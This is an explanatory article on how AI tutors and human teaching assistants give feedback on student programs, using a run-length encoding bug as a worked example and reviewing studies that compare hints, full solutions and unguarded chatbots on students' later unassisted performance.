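# Good AI feedback on student programs: guiding learners without giving away the solution

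## Feedback on student programs and the teaching assistant's job

Feedback on student programs is the information learners get about the code they write for an exercise. It ranges from a pass or fail to a conversation with a teacher about how the program works and where it goes wrong. University courses have long split the job of giving feedback between software, which checks whether a program produces the right results, and teaching assistants, often older students who help beginners one at a time. Large language models have recently become another source. They can comment on a faulty program within seconds, but the comment often includes the corrected program, which is a problem in a course because students are supposed to write the program themselves.

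A *submission* is the program a student hands in for feedback, finished or not. Courses usually check submissions with *unit tests*. A unit test runs the program on one fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. If a function called `rle` should turn `AAABB` into `A3B2`, the test can be a single line of Python: `assert rle("AAABB") == "A3B2"`. A *reference solution* is a correct program for the same exercise, written by the teacher or generated by a model. Many feedback tools compare the submission with it.

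A *large language model* (LLM) is a program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece from the text so far. Its output depends on the *prompt*, which is the text a user supplies, and on its parameters, which are internal numbers that its developers set by training it on very large amounts of writing and code. An LLM's comment on a student's program can be fluent and confident but false, because nothing in this process checks the comment against what the program does unless someone adds a step that runs the program.

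### When the tests fail

Students usually need help when a submission fails its tests. The failure message shows that the output is wrong, and perhaps what it should have been, but it doesn't locate the fault in the code, which beginners find hard to do. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes students in an online MIT course who struggled for several hours and then posted their programs on the discussion board, where a reply could take hours or days. One student's function returned an empty list in a special case where it should have returned `[0]`. Someone correctly replied that the code should return `[0]` there, but didn't explain how to make the change. The student then changed the starting value of the result list to `[0]`, which fixed the special case but added an extra zero to the front of every other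 answer. The student asked for help again and got no reply.

Many requests for help concern this sort of fault, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) studied an online course at Aalto University in Finland, where students could request help only after a submission had failed its tests. They classified 150 of the requests and found logic errors in 72% and syntax errors, which a computer can point to by line number, in 8%.

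Human assistants could help, but there are seldom enough of them. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports waiting times in an introductory computer science course at the University of Illinois, where staff held office hours 14 hours a day on weekdays. On deadline days in autumn 2021, with 1,277 students enrolled, the average student waited 57.5 minutes and then got 5.3 minutes of help. The following spring, when the class was half the size, the average wait was 39.1 minutes and students got 13.3 minutes of help. Written help can take even longer. *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an online data science course in which the instructor took 13.5 hours on average to reply, while an AI hint took about 20 seconds. The instructor's average is based on only 16 requests, and most of the delay occurred while the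 instructor was offline.

Automatic tests relieve the staff. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) reports that assistants in one course, about one for every ten students, spent 90% of their laboratory time checking whether programs were correct before software took over that task. Only 10% was left for advice, which had nearly all the educational value.

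Automated tests and human assistants give students different kinds of help. In *Feedback on Student Programming Assignments*, Kristiansen, Nicolajsen and Brabrand (2023) randomly assigned first-semester students in Copenhagen to work on one exercise with human assistants, with software that returned only a verdict, or with both; 117 took part. More than 60% of students with both passed every test, against about 45% with the software alone and about 30% with the assistants alone. Only the difference between having both and having assistants alone was statistically significant. Students who had only the verdict tended to report the most frustration, and the women in that group also reported more unmet need for help. The researchers call the software a judge and the assistant a coach, and a language model that comments on programs might serve as the coach.

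### What a good assistant does

Hellas and colleagues describe what a model would do if it matched a good human teaching assistant. It would explain and give feedback without falsehoods or "spoilers" about the solution. It would also help students understand the concepts, challenge them to reason about their own work, and adapt to what each one currently understands. These demands depend on one another. A true explanation can still be useless if it is pitched at the wrong level, as with the stray zero, and a student who has just read the solution has little left to reason about.

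To adapt to a student, assistants need to find out what the student knows, and they mostly do this by asking. *Learning from Teaching Assistants to Program with Subgoals* (2023) describes a human assistant who asked whether the learner remembered how to split a string at a certain character. The assistants used the answers to judge which parts needed explaining. When learners asked for the answer code, the human assistants often refused, explained the syntax or the algorithm in words, and let the learners try to write the code themselves.

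Ciego, Steiert and Kapoor (2026), in *Exploring Undergraduate Computing Tutors' Pedagogical Practices*, observed seven undergraduate assistants at the University of Florida through 52 sessions. The assistants explained something in 42 sessions and asked questions in 41. In 16, they asked the student to trace the program, for example by saying what a line would print. They were good at explaining concepts and getting students started, but weaker at debugging. When debugging, they tended to steer the student to a place in the code, have the student change it or take the keyboard and change it themselves, run the program, and then, if the change had worked, explain it.

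Recordings from the University of California San Diego show a larger gap between how tutors should help and how they do. Krause-Levy, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Student-Tutor Interactions in Computing*, analysed 82 debugging sessions from a first programming course. The tutor gave the student the solution in 64.6% of them, and the student worked it out in 24.4%, although every tutor had to take a training course that teaches the opposite approach. In nearly half the sessions nobody ran the program. The researchers suspect that tutors gave away solutions because the queue sometimes held more than 60 students and because it is awkward to refuse an answer to a fellow student. The tutors uploaded the recordings themselves and may have left out their worst sessions, so actual practice may be worse than these figures suggest.

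Human help is not always right either. Phung and colleagues found the instructor's replies incorrect or insufficient about half the time, although these were hard cases in which an AI hint had already failed to help the student. "As good as a human assistant" is therefore an ambiguous standard for an AI tutor. Human assistants working on the night of a deadline often give the answer away, so a designer who wants students to learn debugging should aim for the ideal that Hellas and colleagues describe.

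### Coding assistants and earlier hint tools

Most AI programming tools have a different purpose from a teaching assistant. GitHub Copilot works inside the programmer's editor and suggests code that fits what is already there. Its typical user can program and wants finished code sooner. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, consider such tools unsuitable for first-year teaching because a beginner's assistant should guide the student to the solution, not supply it. Copilot succeeds when it supplies a corrected function that passes all the tests, but a tutor that does the same has usually failed. The same underlying model can do either job, so which one it does has to depend on the instructions and checks the designer adds.

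Software gave hints on student programs well before language models. Singh and colleagues' tool took a reference solution and a list of typical mistakes from the teacher, then searched for the smallest set of corrections that made the submission behave like the reference. It found one for about 65% of incorrect submissions. SARFGEN, described in *Data-Driven Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Exercises* (2017), used other students' correct programs instead and repaired 89.7% of incorrect submissions, in under two seconds on average. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated Feedback Generation for Programming Exercises*, Keuning, Jeuring and Heeren (2018) examined 101 tools and found that they mostly identified mistakes and less often helped students fix them or take a next step. Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the landscape of automated feedback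 generation techniques for programming exercises* that language models have since outperformed the older techniques, but that the models' false responses remain a problem.

Some of these older tools had the full repair before they displayed anything. Singh and colleagues let the teacher choose how much of it to show: the line number, the faulty expression, the part to change, the new value, or some combination. *A Survey of Automated Programming Hint Generation* (McBroom, Koprinska and Yacef, 2019) defines a hint as any feedback that improves a student's knowledge of how to complete the exercise, so the whole list of edits also counts. For teaching, it is more useful to define a *hint* narrowly, as feedback that helps the student find the next step but leaves the student to take it.

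### A faulty program

Run-length encoding is a simple way to compress text. It replaces each run of identical characters with the character and the length of the run, so `AAABB` becomes `A3B2`. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez took the exercise from a first-year examination at the University of Barcelona, where 60 of 116 submissions failed the unit tests. A beginner might write this:

```python
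def rle(s):
    out = ""
    count = 1
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] == s[i-1]:
            count += 1
        else:
            out += s[i-1] + str(count)
            count = 1
    return out
```

The idea is sound. The loop starts at the second character (Python numbers positions from 0) and compares each character with the one before it. If the two are equal, the run continues and `count` goes up by one. If they differ, a run has just ended, so the function appends the old character and its count to `out` and starts counting again. On `AAABB`, with `count` at 1 and `out` empty before the loop, the steps are these:

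| `i` | `s[i-1]` and `s[i]` | What happens | `count` afterwards | `out` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `A`, `A` | equal: the run continues | 2 | `""` |
| 2 | `A`, `A` | equal: the run continues | 3 | `""` |
| 3 | `A`, `B` | different: write the run of `A` | 1 | `"A3"` |
| 4 | `B`, `B` | equal: the run continues | 2 | `"A3"` |

The loop ends there and the function returns `A3`. It counted the two `B`s correctly, and `count` still holds 2, but the function writes a run only when a different character follows it. Nothing follows the last run, so it is always lost. `ABC` gives `A1B1`, and `AAAA`, which is a single run, gives an empty string.

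The fault is difficult for a beginner because a line is missing and none of the existing lines are wrong. A student who notices that the end of the output is missing may well suspect that the loop stops too early and change the range to `range(1, len(s) + 1)`. This takes the student further from the answer, because the program now tries to read a character beyond the end of the string and crashes.

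The repair is one line after the loop, just before `return out`:

```python
    out += s[-1] + str(count)
```

In Python `s[-1]` is the last character of `s`, so this line writes the run that was still open when the loop ended, and `AAABB` now gives `A3B2`. It also introduces a new fault. The empty string has no last character, and `rle("")` stops with an `IndexError`. The original program handled that input correctly, by returning an empty string, so a student who adds the bare line may see the failed tests pass and a test that used to pass fail. The line needs a guard:

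```python
    if s:
        out += s[-1] + str(count)
```

Python treats an empty string as false in a condition, so the function now skips the line when there is no run to write.

A language model can produce this repair immediately. Even GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote corrected versions of the Barcelona students' faulty run-length programs that passed the unit tests in 94.1% of cases. But the student is there to learn to find the repair. A good teaching assistant who saw the missing line might still ask only what `count` holds when the loop ends, and then wait. The design problem is to get a model to respond this way, with a comment that is accurate for this program and leaves the missing line for the student to write.

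## Why learners are given clues before code

People get good at something by doing it, so students learn to debug by finding bugs themselves. If the feedback includes the corrected program, the student no longer has to find the bug. A clue leaves the search to the student but narrows it enough for a beginner to succeed. Research on teaching supports all of this to some degree, but it also gives reasons to show the solution at some point, and occasionally quite early.

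In the run-length program, working out why the last run is lost is harder than typing the missing line. A sentence that explains the cause does that step for the student as fully as code would.

### Practice on the step itself

Many early programming tutors drew on ACT-R, a theory of cognition that separates knowing facts from knowing how to do things. A student may be able to say what a variable is without knowing when a program needs one. Marwan, Williams and Price (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints* that, under this theory, people learn how to do things by repeatedly solving problems. The theory doesn't support leaving students stuck, because they are unlikely to learn much from a search that never reaches a correct answer.

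Sale and Muldner's *Learning with an algebra computer tutor* reviews several studies in which students learned more when they had to produce something themselves. In one, human tutors responded to errors more often by giving the answer than by prompting for it, but students learned more from prompting. In two others, students solved problems with an example to consult. They learned more when the example differed somewhat from the problem than when it matched closely, presumably because they couldn't just copy it.

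Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring research is often cited for the idea that help should follow the student's steps. According to Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, the review's main result was that software that gave feedback on each step helped students learn almost as much as human tutors did, and the important factor was responding to the steps and not just the final answer. Asking what `count` holds after the loop responds to a step, which unit tests can't do because they check only the final answer. But a tutor can also respond to each step by supplying it, so the review is better evidence for following a student's work closely than for withholding answers.

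Manu Kapur's idea of *productive failure*, from 2008, is that students can learn more from a lesson if they first try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, point out that this works only if a consolidation phase follows, in which students contrast their attempts with other cases or build on them. The theory also predicts that students will find the work harder while they wait for help. It therefore supports delaying a solution, but a tutor that never discusses one leaves out the consolidation phase.

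### Clicking through to the answer

Older tutoring systems typically gave help in a fixed order, from vague to explicit, so the answer was always a few clicks away. In a geometry tutor that Sale and Muldner describe, a student stuck on the radius of a circle first saw a message naming the value to enter, then a question about how to calculate it from the diameter, then the rule that the radius is half the diameter, and finally the number. Researchers call the last message a *bottom-out hint*, although it is the answer and the student only has to copy it.

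Many students clicked the help button repeatedly to get to the answer, without reading the earlier messages, and then copied it into the box. Baker and colleagues called this habit *gaming the system* in 2004. Pisan reports that students who extract answers this way learn substantially less than those who reason. But the answers may not be the reason they learn less. Students who click through may be bored, or too far behind to understand the vaguer messages, and might have learned little from any kind of help.

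Students also copy without setting out to cheat the system. In VanLehn's 1990s experiments, students working on paper with solved examples beside them often copied from the examples and missed chances to learn. Very specific feedback can have a similar effect even when it contains no solution. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) describes an experiment with LOGO, a programming language in which commands steer a "turtle" around the screen. Students who received very specific feedback on each attempt to rotate the turtle did not develop an estimate of the angle. With less of this feedback, students used strategies that took more of the problem into account.

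### What the feedback averages measure

People who argue for clues often cite large reviews of feedback research. These reviews report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A *d* of 0.5 means the average student with feedback scored half a standard deviation higher than the average student without it.

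Hattie and Timperley compiled results from 74 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The average effect on achievement was 1.10 for cues, 0.37 for corrective feedback and 0.14 for praise. The typical effect of all the influences on schooling that Hattie had examined was 0.40. The figure for cues is about three times the figure for corrective feedback, but the comparison is unreliable because the first comes from three meta-analyses and the second from 25, with different students, subjects and tests. Corrective feedback also includes telling students only whether their answer is right.

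Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, reanalyzed the individual studies behind many of these summaries. They removed duplicates and studies from outside education, leaving 435 with more than 61,000 participants. After they also excluded extreme values, the average effect of feedback was 0.48, well below the 0.79 in the earlier review. Rewards and punishments averaged 0.24 and corrective feedback 0.46. Feedback they classed as "high-information" averaged 0.99, but this figure combines only 42 results, which varied widely.

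These categories do not separate clues from answers. Corrective feedback, as Wisniewski and colleagues define it, typically includes the correct answer. High-information feedback adds information that helps learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation, so the most effective category may also contain the answer. Pisan lists revealing the answer among the harmful kinds of feedback, but corrective feedback's average effect of 0.46 doesn't fit that description. The figures do suggest that students benefit from learning why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time, which a corrected program alone doesn't show them.

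Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found that in digital learning environments, even telling learners only whether an answer was right worked better than no feedback. This may not be enough for programming. *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (2019) reports an experiment with 46 students in a second programming course. One group learned only what was wrong, another also learned about the gap between their work and the goal, and a third received hints as well. Knowing what had failed did not help students enough and may have encouraged them to game the system, but the hints had no detectable effect on performance either.

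Whether a clue works depends on what the student already understands. Hattie and Timperley conclude that feedback is most powerful when it addresses a faulty interpretation, and that students who lack the necessary knowledge need further teaching instead. Feedback also has its greatest effect when students are confident in a wrong answer. A student who is sure the run-length function works may learn a lot from seeing that `AAAA` returns an empty string. But a student who doesn't know that a variable keeps its value after a loop ends needs someone to explain that before a question about `count` will be much help.

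In one study in the same review, delaying feedback made almost no difference on easy questions (−0.06) but helped considerably on difficult ones (1.17), perhaps because students used the delay to think. A missing line is a difficult fault for a beginner, so there is some reason to wait after giving a clue. Longer explanations are not always better. When students answered multiple-choice questions about a text, those who saw only the correct answer did better afterwards than those who also went through why the other options were wrong.

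Sale and Muldner ran one of the few experiments that compare clues with answers directly. They analysed data from 47 undergraduates who solved 12 algebra problems with a computer tutor. The help button gave one group only clues, such as which variable to move to the other side of the equation and by what operation, and gave the other group the exact equation to type. The two groups scored almost the same on a later test after adjustment for their earlier scores (*p* = 0.75). With about 24 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that answers were worse. An earlier experiment with human tutors, some of whom could give only general prompts, also found similar test scores.

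Students who asked for more clues tended to improve more between the two tests, while requests for answers were almost unrelated to improvement. After adjusting for earlier scores, however, each extra answer requested was associated with a score about 0.37 points lower on a 40-point test, and each extra clue was associated with almost no difference. Students chose how often to ask, so these patterns may partly reflect who was struggling.

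### The case for showing the solution

A *worked example* is a complete solution with its steps explained. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same kind of problem without help. The usual explanation, from cognitive load theory, is that working memory is limited. Beginners who don't know what kind of fault to look for may use most of their attention searching for it and have little left for understanding why a repair works, whereas a worked example removes the need to search.

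This raises the possibility that some students who click through to the answer are looking for an example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tested the idea with activity logs from a geometry tutor. They reasoned that a student who learns from an answer must spend time thinking about it, either before typing it in or afterwards. The logs recorded only how long each action took, so they estimated each student's thinking time as follows:

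thinking time = (*T*₁ − *E*) + (*T*₂ − *N*)

Here *T*₁ is the student's median time between seeing the final hint and entering the answer, and *E* is the time it takes to type an answer, about one second. *T*₁ − *E* estimates how long the student thought before answering. *T*₂ is the student's median time on the next action, and *N* is how long that action usually took when the previous step had not needed a final hint. *T*₂ − *N* estimates how long the student thought afterwards. The estimate uses medians so that a few long breaks do not distort it.

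Among 18 students, this thinking time correlated at 0.48 with improvement from pre-test to post-test, while total time on the tutor correlated at only 0.23. In another group of 19 students, who had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, the correlation for thinking time was 0.41. Thinking time was unrelated to pre-test scores, so it did not simply reflect how much geometry a student already knew. It could still reflect how careful a student was, and careful students might have learned more from any kind of help. But the results are evidence against treating every request for the answer as cheating.

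According to Slava Kalyuga's work on the *expertise reversal effect*, the best amount of guidance falls as skill grows. Detailed guidance that helps a beginner can become less effective, or get in the way, once a student knows how to proceed. This is awkward for tutors that withhold solutions, because they serve beginners, who most need a full example.

There is little evidence yet on how the effect applies to comments on student programs. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026), students in an online web development course received comments with different amounts of guidance, chosen at random for each assignment. Compared with no comments, descriptions of the errors alone cut the time to a correct solution by about 18%, and descriptions with explanations and next steps cut it by about 11%. These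 effects did not differ clearly between novices and advanced students. However, the "novices" included people with up to three years of programming experience, and the researchers measured speed, not learning.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. A tutor must decide when to give information or help and when to withhold it, so that students learn as much as possible. Hou and colleagues write that students may succeed without learning if the tutor writes whatever they ask for, and may neither succeed nor learn if it only asks questions.

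The dilemma explains why the evidence looks inconsistent. The same line of code can get one student unstuck after a long search and give away a fault that another was about to find alone, so an average over both may show no effect. The dilemma gives no formula for the right amount of help, so a designer needs to know what the student has already tried, what they understand, and how they will use the help.

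Hou and colleagues argue that asking "how much to give away" confuses how much of the work the tutor does with how much the student has to decide before getting help. On their principle, a tutor may even write the whole program, provided the student has first worked through the decision it depends on. In the run-length exercise, the tutor could ask what should happen to the run that is still open when the loop ends. A student who answers that the function still has to write that run has found the fault. If the same student doesn't know how to get the last character of a string in Python, showing them `s[-1]` gives away very little.

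### Making students explain the code

Marwan and colleagues tested whether students learn more from a suggested edit if they have to explain it. They recruited people without programming experience through an online marketplace for paid tasks and analysed the work of 201. Participants first had 15 minutes to write a program, by assembling blocks of code, that draws a polygon with any number of sides. One group had no help. Every two minutes, a second group could open a suggestion that showed the next edit, with a written explanation. A third received the same suggestions but also had to write at least 20 characters in answer to a question, such as why the system had recommended this edit. All three groups then had 15 minutes for a similar task without help.

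| | No help | Edit and explanation | Edit, explanation and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals completed in the first task, out of 4 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| Participants who finished the first task | 22.2% | 27.8% | 45.8% |
| Average goals completed in the second task, out of 4 | 2.09 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who completed both repeated goals in the second task | 41.2% | 49.3% | 67.7% |

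Both kinds of help significantly increased the number of goals people completed in the first task. In the second task, people who had seen edits without questions did no better than those who had received no help. People who had answered questions completed more goals, but the overall difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). On the two goals that both tasks shared, the group with questions did significantly better than either of the others, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the first result, so it needs confirmation. They found no benefit on goals that were new in the second task.

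Participants who had to answer the questions also opened fewer suggestions, followed more of them, and kept each one open for a median of 27 seconds instead of 16, although they spent part of this time typing. In interviews with ten students who had tried the system earlier, three found the questions confusing or unhelpful, and one complained that "it is just asking me if I understood it". Most of the critics had also failed to finish both tasks, so explaining an edit may be hardest for the students who most need to think about it.

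This experiment had no group that received clues without code, so it can't show that clues are better. The results suggest that an edit helps students finish the current exercise but doesn't necessarily prepare them for the next one, and that having to explain the edit can help prepare them. Marwan and colleagues note that students rarely explain such edits to themselves unless someone asks.

The solution is therefore a poor first response, mainly because a student who has read it can no longer look for the fault, while a tutor who starts with a clue can still show the code later. In studies that compared clues directly with answers, students given clues did about as well on later tests, so starting with a clue seems to have little disadvantage. If the student has made a real attempt and is still stuck, withholding the code longer is unlikely to help, and the code can serve as a worked example.

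For the run-length program, the tutor could then show `out += s[-1] + str(count)` and ask why it must come after the loop and what happens when the string is empty. The tutor could also set a similar exercise, such as finding the length of the longest run in a string. A beginner who checks each run only when the character changes will miss the last run again, but this time will have a reason to check the end of the string.

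## What experiments show about AI answers and AI hints

The algebra tutor in Sale and Muldner's experiment could show only clues and answers that its designers had prepared. A language model can answer almost any exercise, and students can ask it for anything. Experiments with such models usually compare two or three conditions. An *unguarded chatbot* gives the solution when a student asks for it. A *guarded tutor* often runs on the same model, but its designers have set it up to give hints instead of solutions. A control group works without AI.

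In nearly all of these experiments, students did better on exercises while they had the AI. Unguarded chatbots lowered students' later scores without AI in some experiments, made no difference in others and raised them in a few. Guarded tutors have a better record, mainly because students who used them did not fall behind. Those students seldom learned more than students without AI.

### Practice scores and unassisted tests

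Suppose two students have the run-length program that loses its last run. One asks a chatbot to fix it, pastes in the result and passes every unit test. The other works on it for half an hour and still fails the test for `AAABB`. The first student has the better practice score, but that score measures what the student and the chatbot produced together. It would be the same if the student had not read the reply.

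An *unassisted test* is a later test that students take without AI. Here, it could ask them to find the longest run in a string. The exercise should be new, so that students can't pass by remembering the code they pasted. It should also depend on the same idea as the practice, and all groups should take it under the same conditions. A delay makes the test more informative, since students may forget within a week what they could recall after ten minutes.

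The two measures can give different results. In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) had 22 students write Python for 20 minutes with a human partner and for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot. The students scored significantly higher with Copilot. When they attempted the tasks again alone a week later, their scores dropped more on the tasks they had done with Copilot, ending slightly but not significantly lower than on those they had done with a human partner.

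### School mathematics with and without guardrails

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey to an unguarded chatbot, a guarded tutor or no AI. Their main analysis covers 839 students. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems with whatever help their group had, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Every exam problem relied on the same concept as one of the practice problems.

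Both AI versions used GPT-4. The prompt for the unguarded version, GPT Base, contained the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The prompt for GPT Tutor added an instruction to give hints and never the full solution. It also contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected and advice on how to respond to each.

| | No AI | Unguarded chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
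| Practice score, out of 1 | 0.284 | 0.421 | 0.645 |
| Unassisted exam score, out of 1 | 0.321 | 0.267 | 0.317 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI. Students with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher in practice and almost exactly the same in the exam. The guarded tutor prevented the loss that came with the chatbot, but it produced no gain over textbooks and notes. Given the margin of error, its true effect on the exam score could be anywhere from about −0.03 to +0.02.

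Besides withholding the answer, GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each practice problem, which GPT Base lacked. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users might therefore have done badly in the exam because it had taught them wrong methods. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested this explanation and found no evidence that students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base often got wrong through faulty reasoning.

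The researchers concluded that students were copying. The most common request to GPT Base was for the answer. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students reading the solutions should have caught more of the slips. This evidence is indirect but fairly convincing. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which removes one difference between the two versions but also makes copying more rewarding.

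The students did not notice the effect on their learning. Those with the unguarded chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Better programs without better understanding

Iris, a guarded programming tutor at the Technical University of Munich, answers with a clue or a counter-question instead of code (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, *Iris*, 2024). It can read the exercise, the student's code and the test results, so students don't have to paste them in. In a survey of 121 users, 43% said the exercises would be harder without it, but the survey didn't measure how much they had learned.

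*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, summarises an experiment by Patrick Bassner and other researchers at the university. In the experiment, 275 students worked on a programming task with Iris, with ChatGPT, or with ordinary web resources and no AI. Both AI groups scored significantly higher on the exercise than the control group, but neither did significantly better on conceptual understanding or reading code. Students with AI also reported less frustration and mental effort, but only Iris increased their intrinsic motivation.

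In the run-length program, a hint could raise a student's score without increasing what they learn. Iris might point the student to the end of the loop, where they add the missing line and get full marks, perhaps 20 minutes earlier than a classmate without AI. But because Iris told them where to look, the student may not have learned to suspect the end of a loop when the last item is missing. The classmate may have spent the extra time on changes that taught them nothing, so the two could understand the code equally well even though only one has a working program. One exercise may also be too short to change anyone's understanding measurably.

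Students with ChatGPT did not do significantly worse on the learning measures than students with Iris, so the experiment provides little support for the warning in the university's summary that unrestricted AI can hide weaker learning. The experiment gives teachers some reason to prefer Iris for motivation, but no evidence that withholding solutions improved learning.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, found a similar gap in mathematics practice. Students who received AI help after a mistake were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. Their gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material they had practised. *EduGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an undergraduate pilot of a programming tutor that often had students trace a loop or predict an output. The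 tutor's users had a larger learning gain, but the pilot was meant only to show that the approach is feasible.

### ChatGPT outages and homework grades

Students who copy from a chatbot may already be struggling, so comparing heavy and light users can mislead. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) got around this problem by using ChatGPT outages. It studied 113 students who did weekly homework on an online platform for two graduate Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023.

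Nobody had recorded who used ChatGPT. The researchers therefore generated 50 ChatGPT solutions to each question, compared each student's final code with all of them and took the highest similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sign of use. They then estimated an equation of this form:

grade on a question = *β*₁ × similarity on this question + *β*₂ × total similarity on earlier questions + other factors

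The other factors included stable differences between students and between questions, each student's earlier grades, and similarity to classmates' code. The important number is *β*₂, which measures how past copying relates to present grades. In the basic analysis, submitting code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 points higher (out of 1) on that question and 0.02 points lower on all later questions.

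This estimate could still reflect something about the students who copied, so the researchers also used ChatGPT outages, whose timing students can't choose. Students working on a question during an outage were less likely to submit ChatGPT's code, for a reason unrelated to ability or effort. When the researchers used only the differences in similarity caused by outages, each copied answer lowered later grades by 0.06 and no longer had a significant effect on the current grade.

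The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. Taken literally, the estimate means that copying ten answers would lower a student's score on every later question by up to 0.6 points, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. Similarity is also a rough measure, because short correct programs resemble one another whoever writes them. Students could still use ChatGPT on later homework, which may have hidden some of the loss.

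### Two laboratory experiments on learning Python

Lehmann and colleagues also ran two experiments in a laboratory at a German university, where they could control who could use AI. Participants, most of whom had never used Python, had 45 minutes to work through 24 short lessons, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat window with an OpenAI model that could solve every exercise. Everyone took a 20-question test before the lessons and a similar one afterwards, both without AI.

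In the experiment with 107 participants, those with AI answered 5.4 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, and those without it answered 4.8 more (*p* = 0.38). During the experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which they had not intended. They therefore repeated the experiment three weeks later with 69 new participants, who could copy and paste. Those with AI improved by 5.0 questions and those without it by 4.2 (*p* = 0.31). The participants with AI also completed more exercises during the lessons (18.0 against 14.3), but this brought no clear advantage on the test.

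Access to AI thus had no significant overall effect in either experiment. The accident with copy and paste did change how people used it:

| | Copy and paste blocked | Copy and paste enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per person with AI | 4.45 | 7.71 |
| Share of messages requesting a solution | 42% | 64% |
| Share of messages requesting an explanation | 31% | 18% |

Participants asked for about as many explanations as before. Most of the additional messages were requests for solutions, and with copy and paste enabled, participants sent 42% of those requests without having tried the exercise. A little extra typing had evidently discouraged many of these requests.

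Among people with access to AI who had completed the same number of exercises, each request for a solution was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers on the final test, and each request for an explanation with 0.25 more. Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who asked for more solutions understood each topic less well, while those who asked for more explanations understood it better.

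That interpretation depends on the adjustment for completed exercises. Without it, the association with solution requests was weaker and the one with explanations disappeared. The adjustment is also questionable, because the AI helped people complete exercises. In effect, it compares two people who completed 18 exercises, one who pasted in many of the solutions and one who wrote all the programs and was probably the better programmer. The analysis also adjusted for first test scores, but 20 questions can't capture every difference in ability.

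Another exploratory result, which matters for beginners, is that AI access helped people who had scored above the median on the first test more than those who had scored below it, by about 2.5 questions on the final test. People with AI also rated their own learning about a third of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people without AI who had improved by the same amount. As with the students in Turkey, users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a tutor is effective.

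*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that varied the cost of asking AI for help. People asked significantly more often when the cost was low. From the phase before AI was available to the phase after, average scores rose by 1.95 points for people who never had AI, 1.66 for those with high-cost help and 1.32 for those with low-cost help. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces practice, but the evidence is weak. Even the difference between the no-AI and low-cost groups reached only *p* < 0.10 in a one-sided test.

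### Developers learning a new library

Experienced programmers can also learn less with AI help when the material is new to them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 Python programmers to learn Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

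The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010), and did not finish significantly faster. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The researchers think the control group learned more because it ran into errors and had to resolve them alone. If so, this supports the idea that finding the fault is the useful part of an exercise.

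Shen and Tamkin, who worked on the study at the AI company Anthropic, also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How participants used the assistant | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
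| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 35% | 22 minutes |
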